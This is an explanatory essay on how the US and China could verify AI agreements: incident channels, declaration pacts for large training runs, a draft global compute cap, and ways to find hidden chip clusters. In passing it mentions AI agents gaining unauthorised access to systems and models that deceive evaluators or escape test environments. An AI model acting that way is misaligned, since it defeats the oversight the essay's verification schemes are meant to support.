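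Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to start a dialogue on AI. Beijing announced this as a formal outcome while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments published lists of what they had agreed, and both lists include the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "SI" (short for "super intelligence").

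The November commitments are much looser. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had also agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

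| Commitment | Form | What anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written, in each government's own summary | Whether the meetings take place |
| Incident channel | Written, in the same summaries | Whether messages get through, but not whether each side reports every incident |
| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken, by Trump | Nothing until the governments say what the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent | Very little, because the rule is unclear and the evidence is secret |

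Bessent's description of the military agreement contains two different rules. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account is even more general. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

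The incident channel is more concrete, but silence on it would be hard to interpret. If China sends no alerts for a year, it may have had no serious incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them. Each government also has to learn of incidents before it can report them. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo argues that each country first needs rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the United States has no such federal rule.

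The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

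A full treaty can also leave little to check. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party sets up its own oversight body and must report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention has no inspectors, so most of the evidence comes from governments' reports on themselves. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, but a signature alone does not bind them. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations, and the text excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so the convention would be of little help against a secret training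 run.

### How a declaration pact would work

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a *War on the Rocks* article on the lessons of arms control, works through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each state would have to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on chips covered by the agreement. Neither side would have to stop or slow down.

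The pact would operate roughly like this:

1. National laws require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering.
2. A technical secretariat, which both states govern, receives a narrow set of these records.
3. The secretariat compares them with lists of chips and with other monitoring.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, it asks for access to the site under agreed conditions.
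5. The two states decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows. The consequences could start with extra inspections and go as far as suspending access to each other's markets.

The secretariat would have to work quickly. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days. If the secretariat took two weeks to notice a discrepancy and another two to get inside the building, it would arrive about a day before the run ended. Daley points out that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

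Daley assumes, but does not try to prove, that both governments would want such a pact. The proposal works only if both sides value warning, neither expects a brief lead to become permanent, and an agreement can cover the relevant chips.

### Do both sides want warning?

A state benefits from mutual warning if a surprise by its rival would hurt it more than keeping its own work secret would help it. The incident channel is modest evidence that both governments see some value in being informed by the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue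 to discuss AI incidents* reported. A pact that lets both sides keep building is compatible with that statement, even though it sounds like a refusal to negotiate.

However, a declaration reveals more than an accident alert does. A rival can learn from it when a new model is coming and roughly how much computing power the developer has available. A government might readily accept accident alerts but still refuse to declare its training runs.

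David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects the idea that the United States could rely on any Chinese commitment on AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, where his objection is strongest, because the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down while China cheated. If China cheated on a declaration pact, American laboratories would still have been working at full speed. The United States would have disclosed its own runs and received false information in return, which is a real but much smaller harm.

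### Could a brief lead become permanent?

Some invented numbers show why this condition matters. Suppose a successful secret run is worth 3 units to a state, and being surprised by a rival's secret run costs it 5. If both would otherwise train in secret, each is 2 units better off under the pact. Now suppose the leading state thinks its secret run has a probability d of producing a permanent lead worth another 100 units, and that its rival has no such chance. The leader prefers secrecy when

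3 + 100d > 5, that is, when d > 2%

So even a small chance of a lasting victory can keep the leading state out of the pact. If both states thought they had the same chance of winning, and losing the race was as bad as winning it was good, the expected gain and loss would cancel and both would prefer the pact again. The two states can therefore agree most easily when neither knows which will be ahead.

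Trump's public statements do not fit this condition. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said at a press conference on 20 November that the United States was leading, China was second and "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, the United States has a strong reason to keep its largest runs secret. The remark may be mostly a slogan, since his government has also agreed to exchange warnings about accidents.

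Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire thinks this makes cooperation harder, and it probably does for any agreement to limit development. But a close race also helps a declaration pact, because each side has more reason to fear being surprised. If AI systems took over most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow by itself, and the race would be much harder to keep close.

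### Which chips would it cover?

The main difficulty is compiling a list of chips that both governments trust. The United States can estimate how many American chips China has bought, but China increasingly makes its own. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build a domestic alternative, though he thought they were probably many years behind. A pact would still have to cover Chinese-made chips, and Washington would have to rely on Chinese figures for them unless inspectors could visit the factories.

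Smuggled chips create a more awkward problem, because an honest Chinese declaration would have to include chips that reached China in violation of American law. The United States could promise not to prosecute anyone based on the list, but it would be very tempted to use the list to find and close the smuggling routes. China would know this and might leave those chips out, even if it did not intend to hide a training run.

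Other countries matter too, since Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need help from the states that host chips and cloud services. It would also need a rule for deciding when several smaller runs count as one large one.

Even a complete list of training runs would miss some gains in capability, because reasoning models can do better without a new training run by using more computation when they answer a question. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning sign that is practical for now but would need regular revision.

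### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring tools can make a pact harder rather than easier, because the tools that find violations can also find secrets. Nuclear arms control has the same trade-off between transparency and security, and AI is now making monitoring tools better at finding both violations and secrets.

Suppose a pact requires every large data centre to report each hour how many of its chips are working, and ordinary statistics let the verifier detect a hidden run that uses as little as 5% of the chips. A new AI tool lowers this threshold to 2%. But the same tool can compare the times at which chips fail and work out which data centres share a weak power supply, which would be useful to know in a war. When the monitored state finds out, it agrees to provide only weekly totals. From those, even the new tool can detect only runs that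 use at least 10% of the chips, so the verifier is less able to detect hidden runs than it was before the tool was introduced.

Domestic politics can make this worse. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban used the real uncertainty over whether a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible in principle. Opponents stressed the assumptions under which it would work and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. The science narrowed the range of reasonable views but did not settle how much risk to accept. Critics of an AI pact could likewise demand the detection of ever smaller runs. Meeting each demand would require more access, which would revive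 the fear of spying.

One reply, made in Lawfare, is that cryptographic methods can prove compliance without revealing secrets. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case. In the example, the data centre could prove each week that its chips had done no more than the declared work, without reporting when any of them failed. The verifier would have no hourly figures to analyse, even if its tools improved.

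This reply is strong for information that passes through the agreed system, but not for what a rival can piece together from other sources. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works against a hostile state across a whole agreement.

Daley's argument also depends on how monitoring improves. A tool that works on data the monitored state hands over gives that state a reason to hand over less, which can narrow the room for agreement. Better satellites work without the state's permission and can reduce the need for access, as they did before the SALT I missile talks.

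To limit arguments over hypothetical cheating, Daley suggests that the two sides test the equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree in advance on what kind of violator to simulate, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them and publish the margin of error. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI moves too fast for a 20-year programme, so the tests would have to run in short cycles. The two sides could start with their existing dialogue, which IFP, an American think tank, recommends using to prepare verification measures.

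### From a goal to a checkable claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the US and China could turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026.

"No dangerous surprises" is a goal, for example, but a verifier can't check it. A pact could turn it into a rule that neither side starts a run above 10^26 FLOP without declaring it 30 days ahead. That rule depends on at least three claims:

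- The list of covered chips is complete.
- Each declared run used the amount of computation declared for it.
- The chips did not have enough capacity left over for an undeclared run above the threshold.

The November statement on military AI would also need to be turned into a rule that can be checked. The rule might be that a named officer must sign every order to use a weapon before an AI system can carry it out. A verifier with access to the logs could check the signatures and their times, but not whether the officer had thought about each order before signing. Neither military is likely to hand over such logs.

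Shih and colleagues describe three approaches to checking claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they see as complementary. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the researchers call for more testing and for work with public authorities and industry. Under an agreement to declare large training runs, the approaches might involve the following checks. The examples and readiness estimates draw on earlier work by Ansari, Cankaya, Peigné-Lefebvre and their colleagues.

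| Approach | Possible check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors visit a data centre and interview its staff | Usable now, if the state lets them in |
| Proofs | The developer proves cryptographically that sampled training steps match its declaration | In June 2026, about three years from a deployable proof of concept |
| Infrastructure | Equipment in the data centre measures power use or records hashes of its traffic | Rough power monitoring is usable now; the gateway for hashing traffic has been only a design and a simulation |

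The approaches work best together because each covers a different weakness. Inspectors can count chips, including any in nearby buildings that a proof wouldn't cover, but they can't see what the chips calculated last month, which a proof can verify.

Who develops the tools also matters, because Beijing would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device that only American engineers had examined. Shih and colleagues discuss research that both countries could trust. If Chinese and American teams had both tried to break the device and published what they found, each government could rely on its own experts' judgement.

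### What Chinese regulators can already inspect

China already has some powers over training that the US federal government lacks. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). The rules also cover how companies handle and label that data. Some services need a security assessment and an official filing before launch.

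These powers apply only once a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then examine how it trained the underlying model. A laboratory that trains a model only for its own use, or for the army, may never be subject to the rules. An agreement to declare large training runs would have to cover those runs as well.

A newer document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, directly addresses models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during a model's development.

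Lee and Hedlin write that responsibility for oversight in China is also divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot make companies give them access to the companies' most advanced models, according to the Slovenian version of the essay, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The government has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

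American oversight also has gaps. Lee and Hedlin write that a White House agreement on AI safety seems to leave most testing to the laboratories themselves. They put the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one.

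### Why domestic checks do not reassure a rival

Better domestic regulators would help each government learn what its own companies are doing, but not whether the other government is complying. In a pact between states, the prover is the state, including its regulators. Washington would therefore regard a Chinese regulator's certificate as an attestation, even though Beijing would regard it as verification.

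Suppose Beijing certifies that a Chinese company has declared all its large runs. An honest company gets this certificate 99% of the time, and a company that is hiding a run from its own government gets it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the certificate multiplies the odds that the company is honest, as opposed to cheating alone, by

0.99 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 5

That is useful evidence, but if the Chinese government ordered the secret run, it would issue the certificate anyway. The ratio is then about 1, and Washington learns almost nothing about the violation it fears most. An American audit report would be no more useful to Beijing, especially with its most sensitive passages blacked out.

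*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was properly enforcing the rules at home.

Nuclear inspections in China offer a partial answer. *Local detours on a narrow path* acknowledges that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or incentives to enforce a treaty, but notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies. Domestic agencies do not need to be independent if outside inspectors can take their own measurements. An AI secretariat could similarly work with Chinese and American regulators, using their records and choosing which ones to test. However, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China decides which facilities to offer for inspection, and it does not offer its weapons programme.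 Under a similar arrangement for AI, Washington could learn a good deal about commercial laboratories but almost nothing about a military one.

The two governments could also make a more limited agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges on emerging threats and on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. These exchanges would require no verification, because each country could use what it learned to protect itself whether or not the other kept any promises. However, neither country would get advance notice of the other's next large run.

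## A global limit on training and the search for hidden chips

A worldwide cap on training would limit what the United States and China could build, and it would be much harder to verify than a pact that only required them to declare large training runs. Missing a single run would matter more under a cap, because that run may be the one the agreement exists to prevent. Under a declaration pact, the verifier's government would lose some warning.

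Researchers have been drafting such caps since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It aims to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

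### What the draft would ban

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Other runs above 10^22 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve |
| 10^22 FLOP or less | No approval or monitoring |

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical software and self-driving cars.

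For runs in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A company in either country would therefore need a signature from the other country's official to train a fairly modest model.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability roughly threefold each year. At that rate, the 10^24 FLOP needed for a banned model would shrink to 10^22 in

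log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

After that, a developer could train a model as capable as the banned one in a run too small to need approval, so a cap on computation alone would slowly stop working even if everyone obeyed it.

### Gathering the chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. By the draft's estimate, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. (This assumes low-precision arithmetic at about 10^15 operations per second for each chip, more than twice the speed in the report's earlier examples.)

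Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site, but they would keep ownership and could use the chips remotely. Each country would give the technical body a list of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Each country would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until someone had certified their destruction.

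The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and gather all these clusters. That looks too short, because under the timeline in the draft's own appendix, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but would need about two years for the smallest. If a government missed the deadline, other countries would at first struggle to tell whether it was hiding something or was just slow.

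New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those used for AI. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and production would stop at any factory where they could not do this. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

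Inspectors at the monitored sites would use cameras, power measurements, re-runs of declared work and any other methods the technical body approved. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

### Inspections and consequences

A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place that might not be on any list. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the coalition's approval, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

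However, an inspection needs approval by consensus of the coalition's Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country could still rely on its own spies, but this is a serious flaw in a treaty written for two governments that do not trust each other. Denying the inspected country a vote would fix it, if both countries would accept that.

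A violation would first lead to extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb the hardware, and the others would agree not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Neither leading power seems likely to do that. The draft cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

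When a mistake could start a war, the standard of evidence matters a great deal. Suppose 1 in 100 suspicious sites really hides a banned cluster, and a piece of intelligence is 20 times as likely to turn up if the site is guilty as if it is innocent. The probability of guilt is then

20 ÷ (20 + 99) ≈ 17%

That would easily justify an inspection, but it would be a terrible basis for an air strike.

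### Three tasks, and why the third fails first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, Existential Risk Observatory, July 2026) divides the technical work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. It compares eight proposals and finds that they mostly focus on the first task.

They expect the first task to stay manageable as the threshold falls, because inspectors who doubt what a chip is doing can have it turned off. The second has a similar fallback, since governments can stop production at the few factories that matter. The third has no such fallback, because governments can't shut down a building they don't know about.

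If the second task succeeds, the search for hidden chips mainly has to succeed once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips can join the hidden stock. But that stock might last a long time. Owners usually replace AI chips after a few years because better ones come out, even though the old ones still work, and a treaty that froze progress would remove much of the reason to replace them.

The search gets harder as clusters get smaller, for two reasons. The buildings look more ordinary, and there are more of them to check.

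| H100s or equivalent | Power use | Appearance from outside | Data centres worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of this size | Roughly 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | Roughly 10,000 to 30,000 |

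The counts are rough and leave out other buildings with steady power use, such as factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of such buildings.

If chips can be hidden in smaller sites, inspectors have more places to search with the same limited number of inspections. If a country has 400 plausible sites and inspectors choose 20 at random, they have a 5% chance of visiting the one with the hidden chips. With 5,000 plausible sites, the chance is 0.4%. In practice, inspectors would start with the most suspicious sites, but they have less reason to suspect one building over another when the sites are smaller.

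The threshold itself makes an enormous difference. Two of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares set their ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft. At the draft's assumed speed, 10,000 hidden chips would need over three years to break that ban, but only 28 hours to break MIRI's. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, however, the computation needed to match a 10^27 FLOP model would shrink quickly:

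| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 130 days | 3.6 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 14 days | 144 days |

So a looser cap, which is easier to enforce at first, would come to have much the same problem as the strict one.

### What the chip counts imply

*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips outsiders can already account for. Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and had located the sites that held 15% of them, or about 3 million. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, such as permits, company documents and satellite images, so the other 85% are not necessarily secret. An intelligence agency would find more, but no one can tell from this figure how many more.

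Epoch AI could also trace 15.7 million chips, 78% of the total, to the companies that owned them. At least 12.7 million of these must be outside the sites Epoch AI had located, so it knew who owned them but not where they were. Most are presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to map.

Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

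That limit holds only if the known owners are honest. A government could order a well-known company to put some of its chips in an undeclared building, and the list of owners would not change. The limit is also very high compared with what a violator needs. If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, a cluster of 10,000 is 0.05% of the world's stock, so investigators could account for 99.9% of all chips and still miss two clusters of that size.

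The third figure comes from a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found all the test sites that used more than 10 MW, about as much as 10,000 H100s use, but missed all four smaller ones. This is good evidence that a large, ordinary data centre is hard to overlook. However, it is a single public study with few small sites, and it did not test deliberately hidden buildings. Intelligence agencies may do better with smaller sites, while a determined state could make larger ones harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out an actively concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

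### Ten ways to look for a violation

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation they require. The first five in this table can work without the inspected state's permission, the next three require access to its sites, and the last two require rules for chip manufacturers.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs from the inspected state |
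|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Nothing for satellites; aircraft need access to its airspace |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, chips or training runs | Nothing, though the state may punish them |
| Energy monitoring | Unexplained power use | Nothing if spies obtain the data; otherwise help from its power companies |
| Customs data | More imported chips than declared sites need | Nothing if exporting countries share their records |
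| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases | Nothing if foreign banks handle the payments |
| Data centre inspections | Number of chips and logs of their use | Entry to the site |
| Chip factory inspections | Number and type of chips made | Entry to the factory |
| AI developer inspections | Code, training records and staff concerns | Entry, documents and interviews |
| Chip location tracking | Where registered chips are | Chips that it allows to respond |
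| Reports from the chips themselves | Forbidden uses | Chips with the reporting software, left intact |

Only the first five are much use for finding an undeclared site. Inspectors need to know which site to visit, which is why they missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Measuring how long a chip takes to reply can locate only chips that reply.

Getting power records may require more cooperation than Wasil and colleagues' classification suggests. A verifier might steal a rival's grid data, but the best records belong to power companies that the rival's government can control. Scher and colleagues propose using satellites to look for the power lines and substations that a large site needs, then inspecting any site whose power use seems too high. This could work for a site with 100,000 chips but not for one with 100.

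Purchase records are more promising for small clusters. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 chips. If manufacturers' records show that 50,000 chips went to a country and its declarations list 46,000, investigators can ask about the other 4,000. But the records become less reliable once the first buyer resells the chips. The draft estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so investigators there would start with a very large number of unaccounted-for chips and few purchase records to trace them.

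Financial records can help law enforcement find hidden activity. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's report of suspicious payments that helped uncover an international bribery scheme, after which the authorities seized more than $100 million. Those authorities could make arrests and seize assets. Investigating a state that is hiding its own chips would be harder because the state controls its police and many of its banks.

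### Informants, interviews and spies

Even if a secret data centre looks ordinary from outside, it needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. If 200 people work there and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is less than 10%. The real chances could be much lower if the state picks loyal staff and tells each of them very little.

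The MIRI draft tries to encourage reports by requiring members to offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel documents, and by barring employment contracts from forbidding reports. Wasil and colleagues point to a US case in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. Money alone would not be enough for an engineer at a secret military site, who would first need to get out of the country alive. Scher and colleagues leave out rewards, partly because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

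Some employees may have no safe way to contact a verifier. Regular interviews would help, and an informant would not stand out if inspectors spoke to everyone at a laboratory. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on subjects it restricts. It puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, which is a manageable number to interview. But it also lets the researcher's own government supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. A Chinese researcher is unlikely to reveal a secret project with a Chinese official in the room, and an American might be just as cautious in front of the FBI. The two sides could agree to private interviews, but each government would worry that the other was using them to recruit spies.

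Intelligence agencies would probably supply many of the best leads. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, and each would reach its own conclusions. Members could share intelligence in return but would not have to. Voluntary sharing is realistic, since no agency wants to expose its sources, but countries without large spy services would have to trust much of what the United States and China told them. That dependence also gives the two powers an incentive to overstate weak evidence when they want an inspection.

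### Could it work within a few years?

In the best-known hopeful assessment, Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious work. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, but monitoring devices outside the chips might take only months to build and install. The results could be checked in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues also propose for testing models.

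The paper deliberately addresses a hard version of the problem. It assumes that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better methods would rapidly reduce the computation needed, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even those uses. Pointing out that training needs less computation over time or that chips may be scattered therefore doesn't rebut the paper.

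But their solution to both problems is to monitor small data centres as well as large ones, which works only for data centres that the verifier knows about. For undeclared sites they give a crucial role to satellites and intelligence, the methods that get worse as sites get smaller. Their optimism and the pessimism of *How to Catch a GPU* are therefore mostly about different tasks, and both could be right. (Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, also contributed to the hopeful report.)

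The UN Scientific Advisory Board offers another reason for hope. It reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. Larger runs need larger sites, which are easier to see. This helps a verifier watch the leaders of an AI race, but it helps less with a fixed cap, because a violator only has to exceed the cap, and reaching a given level of ability takes less computation every year.

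Research restrictions could slow that decline, so hopes for a long-lasting cap depend on governments being able to enforce the restrictions. At least some research would probably continue in secret, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new training method, and even the MIRI draft says that small projects would be hard to detect.

The two sides also differ over which countries have to take part. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could succeed without every country if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is plausible if the missing country is small and imports all its chips, but it would not work if the United States or China refused. MIRI's draft estimates that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Supporters of a halt assume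 that leaders who understood the danger would want one. In 2025, they acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist, and the 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing have produced nothing close to a cap.

Waiting could also make compliance technically harder to verify. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If models can do much of that research themselves, inspectors will have the much harder job of checking both whether anyone is training new models and what existing ones are used for. tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, quotes an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that such tools did not yet exist.

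A global limit on training would be easiest to enforce if it were high and introduced soon. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need 3.2 years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP. If 200 people worked there and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one did so before the run ended would be about 96%. After two more years of progress in training methods, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 130 days, and the chance of a report in that time would be about 30%.

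If governments spent five years building a monitoring system before agreeing on a cap, the computation needed to train a given model could fall threefold each year, or 243-fold in total. A job that once took 100,000 chips would then take about 400, few enough to fit in an ordinary-looking building. Governments could start collecting purchase records and lists of large data centres now, without waiting for new equipment or agreement on where to set the cap.
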